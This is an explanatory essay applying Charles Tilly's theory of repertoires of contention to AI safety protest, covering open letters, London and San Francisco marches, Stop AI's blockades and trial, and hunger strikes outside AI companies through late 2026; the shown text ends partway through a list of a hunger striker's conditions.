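# Charles Tilly's repertoires of contention applied to AI safety protest

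## What Tilly meant by a repertoire

AI safety protesters ask companies and governments to halt, slow or control the development of advanced artificial intelligence, because they think it endangers humanity. They have made that demand through open letters, demonstrations, blockades and hunger strikes, and some employees of AI companies have made it from inside. Fear of a catastrophe does not by itself explain why someone would write a letter rather than chain a door shut, and these forms of protest are much older than the technology. The American sociologist and historian Charles Tilly (1929–2008) spent three decades studying why people protest in the ways they do. He argued that people in a given time and place learn a small number of ways to make public claims and mostly keep to them. He called that set a repertoire of contention.

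### Four events in London

Tilly's *Contentious Performances* (2008) begins with three news items from the *Gentleman's Magazine*, all dated 9 May 1768. A crowd of watermen, the dock workers and boatmen who serviced ships on the Thames, gathered outside the Lord Mayor's headquarters to ask for help with their wages. The Lord Mayor told them to have a petition drawn up and promised to present it to Parliament. They gave him three cheers and went home. That night a different crowd came to the same building carrying a red cap and a gallows with a boot hanging from it. The boot was a pun on Lord Bute, the king's Scottish adviser, and the cap stood for a Scotch bonnet. The crowd was miming Bute's execution. Peace officers seized some of the ringleaders and the rest scattered. The same day the city's hatters "struck", a word that came from sailors, who struck (lowered) the sails of ships they refused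 to man until their masters met their demands.

Tilly contrasted these with a meeting on 31 January 1834. The Central Anti–Corn Law Society advertised it in a newspaper three days ahead, as a public meeting in a tavern on the Strand to oppose the tariff on imported grain. A chairman presided over speeches, and the audience cheered the statements it approved of. The meeting then voted for a petition, which went to Parliament without a Lord Mayor to carry it. Parliament kept the tariff for another dozen years, while the tariff's opponents met, petitioned, lobbied and talked to the press.

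All four events belong to what Tilly called contentious politics, in which people make claims that bear on someone else's interests and a government is involved as claimant, target or third party. The watermen first pressed their employers and only later turned to officials, but Tilly counted even a dispute between private parties if a government only monitored it and stood ready to step in. A protest outside a company's office qualifies on the same terms. An argument over which football team to support does not qualify. Neither does a baseball team's teamwork, which is collective action without a contentious claim.

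A performance is one recognisable way of making a public claim, such as a march, a petition or a strike. Londoners in 1768 understood what a crowd with a gallows was doing without explanation, and newspaper writers asked mainly who had taken part, over what, and how. A repertoire is a set of performances. Tilly also identified two units smaller than a performance, the single action (cheering, marching, breaking a window) and the interaction, which includes the other party (breaking the window of a particular bank). He treated recruiting, planning and fundraising as possible causes of public claim-making, separate from the claim-making he wanted to explain.

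### From Burgundy to Britain

Tilly recalled in the preface to *Contentious Performances* that the idea came from cataloguing thousands of gatherings that took place in five French regions between 1600 and 1975. He noticed two patterns that seemed odd. First, people kept returning to the same few forms of action. In the 17th century they seized high-priced food, attacked tax collectors and resisted rent increases, and in the 20th they held street demonstrations and mass meetings that were nearly as stereotyped. Second, they never used many forms that were technically open to them and that people elsewhere used readily. Villagers in the 1600s did not strike, picket or strip naked in protest, and their descendants did not attempt suicide bombings or coups. Tilly published the idea in *Getting it together in Burgundy, 1675–1975* (1977), but did not define the term precisely there, according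 to *Repertório, segundo Charles Tilly*, a Portuguese-language history of the concept.

Tilly was more exact in a working paper from the same year, *Repertoires of Contention in America and Britain, 1750-1830* (1977), where he placed the repertoire between two rival pictures of protest. In one, crowds behave in much the same way everywhere, while in the other, protesters calculate and seize any advantage they can. Tilly thought that people choose, sometimes coolly and sometimes in a rush, from a short list of learned actions that fits their setting. The list leaves room to improvise, and he compared it to jazz. In the decade before the American Revolution, Bostonians who opposed British taxes petitioned Parliament, held mock trials of their enemies, sacked officials' houses, and tarred and feathered people who drank tea. They kept finding new ways to broadcast their message as they did so.

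According to the working paper, whether a form of protest enters a group's repertoire depends on the local pattern of repression, the group's past experience of acting together, its daily routines and organisation, and its standards of right and justice. The list deliberately leaves out anger and deprivation. Tilly thought repression was the factor scholars most underrated, at least in its effect on the form of protest rather than the amount. Authorities in 18th-century Britain tolerated, and sometimes encouraged, assemblies that met to prepare a petition for poor relief, but they sent the militia against crowds that gathered at an employer's house to demand work or higher wages. Workers turned to petitions, and after enough years of petitioning they had lost some of their ability to mob an employer when that might have worked better.

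Tilly's systematic evidence came from his study of Britain. He and his students used newspapers, magazines and parliamentary records to build an event catalogue, a list of protest events gathered and coded by fixed rules. It covers 1758 to 1834 and contains more than 8,000 contentious gatherings (his unit of counting, which required at least ten people). For each gathering, the coders recorded who did what to whom as a subject, verb and object, such as a crowd attacking an official or a meeting petitioning Parliament. Tilly could then count verbs of attacking, bargaining or supporting and track them and their targets over the whole period. A tally of riots and meetings alone would not have shown what people did at those events.

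The typical performance changed over this period. In the 1760s people often acted directly against offenders close at hand, and when they wanted something from national authorities they went through a patron, as the watermen did. Many of their performances suited only one target or place. A boot on a gallows mocked Lord Bute, for example, but would have been no use against a grain tariff. By the 1830s public meetings, petitions and demonstrations had displaced much of this direct action, and people addressed Parliament themselves. These newer performances were modular, meaning that people could carry them from one cause, place or group to another with little change. A meeting about religious rights or parliamentary reform could follow the same format as one about the grain tariff, with a chairman, speeches and a vote on a petition.

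Tilly (1984), in *Les origines du répertoire d'action collective contemporaine en France et en Grande-Bretagne*, dated the new repertoire's takeover to around 1832 in Britain and around 1848 in France. He thought the 20th century had changed little, and that even the "new social movements" after 1968 were not a large innovation. On that view, a movement founded in the 2020s starts with tools that were standard before 1850. The essay uses eight examples spread over three centuries, enough to illustrate the claim but far too few to establish it. Tilly conceded this about his four London events. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from the British catalogue, which covers one country and stops in 1834.

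Counting verbs shows that the change came gradually, from one campaign to the next, but not what caused it. Tilly argued that each campaign changes the conditions for later ones. It may change how the authorities respond, introduce a form of protest that others copy when it seems to work, or connect groups that had never cooperated.

### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

Tilly used "social movement" more narrowly than most people do. He meant a combination of three things that developed in western countries in these same decades: a sustained campaign; a set of performances such as special-purpose associations, public meetings, petition drives and street demonstrations; and public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which he called WUNC. Sober dress or the presence of clergy suggests worthiness. Matching badges and a common chant suggest unity. Head counts and signatures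 show numbers, and standing for hours in the rain or accepting arrest shows commitment.

Performances differ in which of the four qualities they can display. An open letter can gather thousands of names, but it shows little commitment because signing takes almost no effort. A hunger strike by two people shows strong commitment but small numbers. A group that is short of one quality may use a performance that displays another, without leaving the standard set.

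### How strong a repertoire is

The word "repertoire" is useful only if it means more than that protests tend to look alike, so Tilly proposed a scale in 1977. He ranked all the forms of action a group might use by how closely they resemble forms the group already knows, then asked how likely the group is to use each one. He drew four possible answers. He described the middle two as an advantage of familiarity and a flexible repertoire, and later called them weak and strong repertoires.

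| Position on the scale | What a record of events would show |
|---|---|
| No repertoire | Familiar forms are no more likely than unfamiliar ones |
| Weak | Familiar forms have an edge, but only for practical reasons, such as the skill with which the group carries them out |
| Strong | Groups prefer familiar forms even at some cost in efficiency; they make small changes, and there is a degree of novelty beyond which they do not go |
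| Rigid | Groups repeat known forms and do not innovate, except perhaps in a crisis that alters the whole set |

Tilly expected most groups with the capacity to act to have strong repertoires. The distinction between weak and strong matters most because tactical good sense is enough to explain a weak repertoire, as when people who are good at organising marches organise marches. Tilly wrote that for the concept to be useful, people's preference for familiar tactics must exceed what efficiency would justify to some degree, must not be explained merely by the information they have, and must lead them to choose differently from people elsewhere.

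Tilly saw that this would be hard to show. If the workers of Boston never sack the custom house, the action may not be in their repertoire, or they may never have had the chance or a good reason. The historical record would look the same either way. Tilly suggested comparing groups: if one keeps using a form of action when its expected costs are relatively high and its benefits relatively low, habit is probably influencing its choice. Occasionally a document provides more direct evidence by recording a group's deliberations or its reaction to news that others have used a form of action foreign to it.

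A second, lingering difficulty is that Tilly sometimes wrote of the repertoire of a whole country under a given regime, sometimes of a pair of opponents such as workers and employers, and sometimes of a single movement. These can lead to different conclusions about how limited a repertoire is. A small group may use only three of the twenty forms in its country's repertoire, but this could reflect the group's size or its members' tastes rather than what people in that country know how to do.

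### Testing the hypothesis

Doherty and Hayes note in a survey chapter that repertoires remain the dominant approach to studying movement tactics. Yet Tilly complained in 2008 that scholars had mostly adopted the term as a label for repetition, without working out what evidence would confirm or refute the hypothesis behind it. He had meant the idea as a provocation for others to check against their own catalogues. Mancur Olson, a theorist of collective action, called it a "dangerous idea" in a public debate, but nobody answered Tilly's repeated calls with evidence. He therefore tested it himself, while admitting that the inventor of an idea is not its ideal judge.

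*Rigidity and Flexibility of Repertoires of Contention*, an article in volume 21 of *Mobilization*, later tested Tilly's prediction that countries would gather around the strong position. It measured the flexibility of each country's repertoire using the *World Handbook of Political Indicators IV*, a worldwide dataset of contentious events from 1990 to 2004, and found that the prediction held. The statistical model separated lasting differences between countries from changes over time within them. Countries with stronger states had more rigid repertoires, and repertoires became more flexible as incomes rose.

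That is real support from data Tilly did not collect, but only at the level of countries. A country can show a stable mix of forms because its laws and grievances are stable, and sorting events into standard types in a dataset will hide some of the variety within each type.

Wada, Koo and Aoki (2024), in *Convention, Protest, or Violence?*, came closer to the mechanism by measuring familiarity directly. They classified the tactics in 17,575 political events from Reuters reports for 2000 to 2004 as convention (lobbying and other institutional routes), protest or violence. For each kind of actor in each country, such as Mexican students, they calculated the percentage of its recorded actions over the previous ten years that fell into each category. To imitate forgetting, they gave the last year a weight of 1, the year before it 0.9, and so on down to 0.1. They then tested whether this history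 predicted the actor's next choice of tactic after controlling for democracy, state capacity, national income and other conditions.

Wada and colleagues estimate that if protest's share of an actor's past actions doubles while violence's share stays the same, the odds that the actor protests instead of using a conventional route rise by about a fifth. If violence's share doubles while protest's stays the same, the odds of violence over a conventional route more than double. They conclude that familiarity arguably predicts tactics better than regime type does.

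Three broad categories are too coarse to distinguish a march from a strike, and Tilly's concept is about choices of that kind. Past behaviour may also predict present behaviour because something else has stayed the same, such as the group's aims or means, which would put the repertoire at the weak position on the scale.

A new movement's history is too short for regressions of this kind, but three simpler tests of Tilly's hypothesis are still possible.

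- **Do a few forms recur?** An event catalogue should show most of the activity falling into a handful of performances, repeated with small changes. If each event looks different from the last, there is no repertoire to discuss.
- **Were the forms borrowed?** Tilly held that people learn performances, so each one should have earlier users and some route by which it reached the new group, such as shared members, training or explicit imitation. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, since two groups can arrive at the same obvious idea separately.
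- **Are feasible alternatives left unused?** This is the custom-house problem again. It takes a form that the group had the means and a reason to use, that comparable groups did use, and that this group nonetheless passed over. If the group had simply judged that the form would fail, a calculating tactician would have left the same gap in the record.

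## Compiling the record: open letters and demonstrations

Finding out whether AI safety protesters keep returning to a few familiar forms of protest requires an event catalogue like the one Tilly built for Britain. The compiler must decide what counts as one event, which sources to search, and how to separate AI safety protest from protest over jobs, copyright, data centres or war. These decisions can change how large the movement looks and what its members seem to want.

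### What counts as an event

*Contentious Gatherings in Britain, 1758-1834* (Horn and Tilly 2009), the public version of Tilly's dataset, includes an event if at least ten people gathered in a publicly accessible place and made a claim, by word or deed, that would affect the interests of people outside the group. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, but having a fixed one stops coders from counting whatever strikes them as important.

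The rule would remove the first protest by the British branch of PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 to campaign for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Only two people took part, outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to the branch's director in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). A lone hunger striker also falls below the threshold, even after 30 days without food.

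Open letters also fail Tilly's rule, because people sign them separately online and never assemble. The rule worked better for petitions, which people often drew up at public meetings. The 1834 tavern meeting against the grain tariff, for example, would be in the record even if no coder had noticed the petition it voted for. The simplest remedy is to keep a second list for letters and very small protests, and never to add the two together.

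Deciding where one event ends and another begins is also hard. PauseAI's own list of its 2023 protests has 14 entries. One covers four days outside Google DeepMind, and another reads only "International protest". On 20 October 2026, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco as part of a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). A coder could count the walkout as one event or 50. Counting 50 fits Tilly's definition better, since a gathering happens in one place, but the coder then needs evidence of ten people at each site.

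It helps to write down exclusions in advance. The *Catalogue of national and regional newspapers* (2025), which covers agitation over parliamentary reform in late 1831, includes public meetings, parades and riots. It excludes planning meetings with little or no public access and meetings that could not be dated. Under those rules, PauseAI's training weekend for about 60 volunteers in London in June 2025 would not count, but its public conference in the European Parliament in February 2026 might.

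### Sources and boundaries

A group's own list is the best place to find small protests, but it doesn't show what other groups did, and PauseAI's 2023 list gives no attendance figures. Local reporters also cover small events and sometimes count the crowd. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen people outside a software conference in September. National outlets tend to focus on a larger story. When PauseAI demonstrated at Downing Street that same week, IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) led with an Anthropic researcher's warning that humanity had a more than 10% chance of going extinct within a decade. Foot, in the local paper, gave the timeframe as the end of this decade and focused on the tens of thousands of people who had just signed up to the campaign.

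A catalogue built from national news will probably show protest rising whenever AI is in the headlines, whether or not more people are protesting. A catalogue built from PauseAI's list will make PauseAI look like the whole movement.

The choice of which protests to include makes an even bigger difference. Between 12 June and 14 July 2025, voice actors demonstrated in Mexico City against voice cloning, animators protested in Annecy against AI-generated film, and Jewish Voice for Peace targeted the data company Palantir over its work for the Israeli military. Only PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind on 30 June was about the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers studying conflict over AI in general have good reason to include all of them. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) also cover lawsuits, vandalised adverts for an AI pendant, Kentucky farmers who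 refused to sell land for data centres, and a strike by 15,000 New York nurses in which AI was one of the issues.

An event counts as AI safety protest only if it combines a demand for limits on advanced AI with fear for humanity as the reason. Many events have only one of the two. At the October rally outside OpenAI, people demanded a freeze on AI development but held signs about the power of big technology companies and about water.

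### The open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, and the list eventually passed 30,000 names. Some early signatures were forged, including Xi Jinping's. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for an influential critique of language models, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present harms such as the exploitation of workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

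That May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It had no addressee and asked for no particular action, which made it easy to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Critics pointed out that the executives could warn of extinction and carry on building AI. The statement is hardly a protest, but PauseAI (2026) cited the three executives' signatures in a press release for a march against their companies.

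In August 2025, PauseAI's British branch wrote a much narrower letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its commitments on AI safety. The complaint concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company had not shown to the government's AI Security Institute before release. More than 60 British politicians signed the letter, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, an account by the branch's organiser.

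In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The institute had asked for a six-month pause two and a half years earlier, but this ban was open-ended. The statement named no addressee, although only governments could enforce such a ban. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and more than 100,000 others followed. Sceptics asked who would enforce the ban, and how scientists could agree that a system was safe before anyone had built it.

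Like the petitions of Tilly's period, these letters are written claims with names underneath. Tilly (2005), in *Popular Contention in Great Britain, 1758-1834*, counted petition drives among the sanctioned routines of social movements, and signing an open letter is also lawful and usually safe. But petitioners had a recipient with a procedure for receiving petitions. AI laboratories have no such procedure, so open letters depend on press coverage and rely more than petitions did on eminent names at the top of the list.

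The August 2025 letter is closest to an older pattern. Campaigners with little standing wrote the text and found politicians to put it forward, much as the watermen of 1768 relied on the Lord Mayor. A coder could count all four texts as petitions, a familiar performance, or treat open letters as a new category of performance. Counting them as petitions seems fairer to Tilly, since a strong repertoire allows for small changes.

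### Demonstrations

In 2023 PauseAI's volunteers protested in London, San Francisco, Brussels, New York, Melbourne and the Netherlands. On 1 November they went to Bletchley Park during the British government's AI safety summit. The crowds were small, and as late as spring 2025 the British branch had never drawn 50 people. More than 100 signed up for its protest at Google DeepMind that June, but estimates of attendance range from "a few dozen", in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, to about 75, in a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*.

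The first coalition march took place in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the present harms of AI and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how the technology develops. One of Pull the Plug's founders also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The marchers started at OpenAI's office and passed those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Transformer's reporter often heard people there mention data centres and their water use, and met a picture-book creator whose flag read "AI is the thief of everything".

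Transformer estimated the crowd at 300 at its peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. PauseAI said more than 300. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalled marching with thousands. The figure of 300 is the most credible, partly because PauseAI had an incentive to give a higher one. Differences on this scale are common. The New Arab's *Protesters rally in London against UK far-right rise* (2026) reported that organisers of a London march against the far right a month later claimed half a million people, while the police said about 50,000.

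Three weeks after the London march, on 21 March, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI and xAI. The group's one demand, posted on its sign-up page, was that every chief executive commit publicly to pausing if all the other laboratories did the same. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported for local television that there were dozens of protesters, while Futurism reported nearly 200. The sign-up page lists 189 people as having attended, but that figure may include people who registered and never came.

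PauseAI predicted that the London march would be the largest protest ever "focused exclusively on the risks of AI", and declared afterwards that it was. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco march, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The two claims could both be true, but the London one depends heavily on which protests and which marchers are counted. The nurses' strike was 50 times larger, and the London figure shrinks if it includes only people who came to demand a pause. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the two main groups at equal strength, which would mean about 150 people for PauseAI, while one marcher guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI. On either estimate, the San Francisco march may have been the larger AI safety protest, if the figure of 189 is roughly right.

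Crowd sizes varied widely in the autumn. The two San Francisco rallies in September and October drew about two dozen people each. Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported that close to 1,000 people marched in London on 21 November from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, but did not say who had counted them. PauseAI organised this march alone and called for an international treaty to halt the training of the most advanced models.

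Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a march over the same route, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at "hundreds". Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a Telugu-language report, called it a huge protest and stressed jobs and inequality. In Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the organisers had complained of misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but not of human extinction, and had invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. A careless coder could easily merge these events, because the February and December marches shared a name and the November and December marches shared a route.

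PauseAI's British organiser wrote in spring 2026 that attendance at its protests was doubling roughly every seven months. A commenter replied that the early figures were nearly flat and that the February total included another group's supporters. At the claimed rate, 300 people in February would have become about 700 by late November, so a crowd of 1,000 would mean attendance had grown faster than claimed. But that is only one event, and the figure probably came from the organisers. A trend based on each season's biggest march also leaves out rallies of two dozen people.

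Supporters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have tried to avoid small crowds by pledging to join a march on Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 people pledge to attend. One supporter who checked in 2026 found a little over 1,000 pledges, though the surge of interest that September may have raised the number. The march does not count as an event under Tilly's rule until people assemble.

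### Coding eight events

The table codes eight events by verb and object, following Tilly. An event is inside the narrow boundary if its main demand was to halt, slow or control advanced AI because of the technology's dangers to humanity. The wide boundary includes events with any demand about how companies or governments develop or use AI. Sizes are the best available estimates, and for the 5 December event, 300 stands in for "hundreds".

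| Event | Action | Main target | Demand | Size | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 30 June 2025 | Rallied outside office | Google DeepMind | Keep promises on safety testing | 60 | Narrow |
| New York, January–February 2026 | Struck | Hospitals | New contracts, with AI among the issues | 15,000 | Wide only |
| London, 28 February 2026 | Marched past offices | AI companies | Support a pause publicly | 300 | Narrow |
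| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | Marched between offices | AI companies | Commit to a conditional pause | 189 | Narrow |
| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | Rallied outside conference | Technology industry | Stop the AI race | 24 | Narrow |
| San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | Rallied outside office | Congress | Freeze development and regulate | 24 | Wide only |
| London, 21 November 2026 | Marched to Downing Street | UK government | Seek a treaty to pause | 1,000 | Narrow |
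| London, 5 December 2026 | Marched to Downing Street | UK government | Regulate AI and limit data centres | 300 | Wide only |

This example illustrates the method and is not a sample. Seven of the eight events are marches or rallies because the example draws on reports of demonstrations, so their similarity is not evidence of a repertoire.

The narrow boundary includes five events and about 1,570 participants, and the wide one includes eight events and about 16,900. Nearly nine in ten participants in the wide total are nurses, and without them it falls to about 1,900, not much above the narrow total. The narrow total also depends heavily on one event, the November march, which accounts for almost two-thirds of it. If only half of the February marchers count as AI safety protesters, the narrow total falls by 150.

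The boundary also affects whom the protesters seem to be addressing. A government is the main target of one event in five under the narrow boundary and three in eight under the wide one. The October rally's target is debatable, because a coder who went by location would record OpenAI, while the demand for regulation was aimed at Congress. If each of the 50 sites in that walkout counted as a separate event, the wide catalogue would grow from eight events to 57, and most of them would come from one coalition's action on a single day.

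## Tracing where tactics came from: blockades, arrests and hunger strikes

If AI safety protesters borrowed their tactics, particular people should link a blockade outside an AI company to earlier blockades. To trace that link, an analyst looks for an earlier use of the tactic, then for the person or text that brought it to the new group (the "carrier"), and finally records what the group changed.

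On 19 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic began trading on the stock market after the largest public offering on record. Police arrested about four people outside its San Francisco headquarters (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). They had been blocking the front doors (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). In New York the same day, police arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the door of the Nasdaq exchange's building in Times Square (Wilkins, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, 2026).

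The two actions look alike, but the San Francisco crowd feared that AI could threaten humanity, while the New York organisers, Stop Funding Billionaires, feared that workers' pension funds would lose money in an AI bubble. Neither group needed to copy the other, since Americans have blocked doors in protest for generations.

### Stop AI and the blockade

The San Francisco blockade tactic can be traced through Guido Reichstadter, one of the four people arrested there. He founded the group Stop AI with Sam Kirchner in 2024, after both had taken part in PauseAI. They wanted to commit civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids when it means breaking the law. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." PauseAI gave a similar account to Transformer for *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Both accounts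 come from PauseAI's side, but Stop AI's conduct since then is consistent with them.

The split between PauseAI and Stop AI is close to a natural experiment, since people with the same fear, the same targets and some shared history ended up using different tactics. The comparison is imperfect because the groups' demands also differ. Stop AI wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence (KALW, 2025), while PauseAI wants a temporary halt.

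Stop AI's notice for a court date lists three early actions. Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road in front of an OpenAI office on 12 September 2024, and blocked the entrance to another office on 24 September and 21 October. On 22 February 2025 the group returned to OpenAI and chained the front doors shut. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, protesters then sat down in front of the doors and refused to move when police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. In Tilly's terms, refusing to move turned the demonstration into a display of commitment, because only the people who stayed risked arrest.

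Accounts of that day disagree about how the protesters blocked the doors, which matters for tracing the tactic. KALW reported that three members chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work. According to the District Attorney's account, which draws on trial testimony and is probably more reliable, they chained the doors and sat in front of them. It was also a Saturday, so the blockade is unlikely to have kept many people from work.

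In October 2024, Stop AI published a post on the online forum LessWrong explaining why it was barricading OpenAI. The post cited two climate groups, Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, as inspirations, according to Techdirt. Reichstadter also had protest experience of his own. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence to protest the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, according to Goldman. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., for the same cause. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video from the bridge, quoted in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

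The blockade therefore has an acknowledged model, and a founder of the group had practised closely related forms of protest two years earlier. The tactics changed only modestly between 2022, when Reichstadter chained himself, and 2025, when the group chained a company's doors. The opponent was now a private company instead of a court, which made the action a matter of trespass and interference with a business.

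### The trial

Arrests gave Stop AI a chance to argue its case in court, and it had planned for that early. The notice for January 2025 said that the two founders would use the necessity defence, which excuses an illegal act committed to prevent a more serious harm, and argue that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. Climate activists had already tried this defence in American courts, so Stop AI may have taken it from them along with the blockade, but the only evidence that it took the defence from them is the resemblance.

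In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office went on stage during a public talk by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and served him with a subpoena. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* reports that the office wanted him to testify as a potential witness and had already tried to deliver the subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. KALW listed the subpoena among Stop AI's direct actions. An event catalogue should probably leave it out, because a public employee was carrying out a routine task in a criminal case, even if the publicity was useful to the defendants. Stop AI's own members have also interrupted speakers. Transformer reports that one climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference in February 2025 to insult the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that another shouted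 at an event with Yoshua Bengio that April.

A judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025. The case reached a jury in 2026 with a single defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had joined the February blockade. Before her hearing, she said her lawyer would argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, testified as an expert witness. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour charges.

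Because of First Amendment concerns, the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, as Gazetteer SF reported in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

Kaufmyn is believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. That is true only if imprisonment means serving a sentence, because Reichstadter was held in the county jail without bond in December 2025 for allegedly violating an order to keep away from OpenAI, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Kaufmyn's supporters call her the "Rosa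 Parks of AI risk", according to the Guardian's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*. The comparison links her to the civil rights movement, but it is praise given afterwards and does not show that anyone in Stop AI learned a tactic from that movement.

Tilly thought repression was an underrated influence on the form that protest takes, and Stop AI is a small test of that idea. After the verdict, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning its attention from company executives to the legislators in City Hall. This shift may not have been a response to punishment, because she dated it to before the stay-away order and said the legislators were the ones who needed to stop the companies. In November 2026, Reichstadter was back in front of a company's doors. Pho reported that the police planned to give him and the other three a ticket and a court date and then release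 them, a fairly light penalty for an action that the local press covered.

It is unclear whether Reichstadter was acting for Stop AI at the time. The group said in April 2026 that it had removed both founders the year before. Two months later, Gazetteer SF described him as the group's best-known affiliated activist, and he appeared with Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall. His membership matters less for tracing the tactic than his presence, because he brought the tactic with him.

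### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter also links the hunger strikes. The table gives the fasts whose dates and demands are best documented.

| Faster and start | Place | Length | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter, April 2022 | Office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County | 14 days | Declare a climate emergency |
| Reichstadter, 1 September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | 30 days | Stop developing advanced AI and help end the race |
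| Michaël Trazzi, early September 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | About a week | Halt development if other companies do |
| Elliot Callender, 23 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Tenth day on 2 December | Any one of eight conditions |

Reichstadter used the same method in the first two fasts. He sat outside an office and asked a named person inside to treat a distant danger as an emergency. He addressed the first fast to the mayor and the second, in 2025, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On the first day of the 2025 fast, he left a letter for Amodei with the security guard in the lobby, asking for a meeting. Two weeks later the company had not responded publicly, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Reichstadter went 30 days without food, twice as long as in the first fast, and received no reply. He stopped because, he told Gazetteer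 SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

The hunger strike's spread to London is unusually well documented. When Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, announced his fast, he expressed support for Reichstadter, and TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) says that Reichstadter's example inspired him. Denys Sheremet fasted alongside Trazzi and continued after Trazzi had fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors. A reporter from The San Francisco Standard watched Reichstadter advise Sheremet on nutrition over a video call, and historians of protest seldom have such an eyewitness account of one protester teaching another.

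Trazzi used his hunger strike to ask Google DeepMind to halt if its competitors did. In March 2026 he organised a march in San Francisco that made nearly the same demand of three companies.

Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, this time at City Hall, in line with the change of target Kaufmyn had described. That fast had presumably ended by 19 November, when police arrested him outside Anthropic. Four days later Callender, 22, began his own fast at the Anthropic building. Several reports on 27 November said he was on his third day, but Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, counted five days from his first daily post. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reported that he was on his tenth day on 2 December. A second protester, Sky Parker, had joined him for a planned four days.

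Callender's main complaint is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train their own successors. He made a noticeable change to the form by publishing eight conditions in advance and promising to stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot lists them:

- Anthropic puts a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
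- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.
- Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else.
- Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
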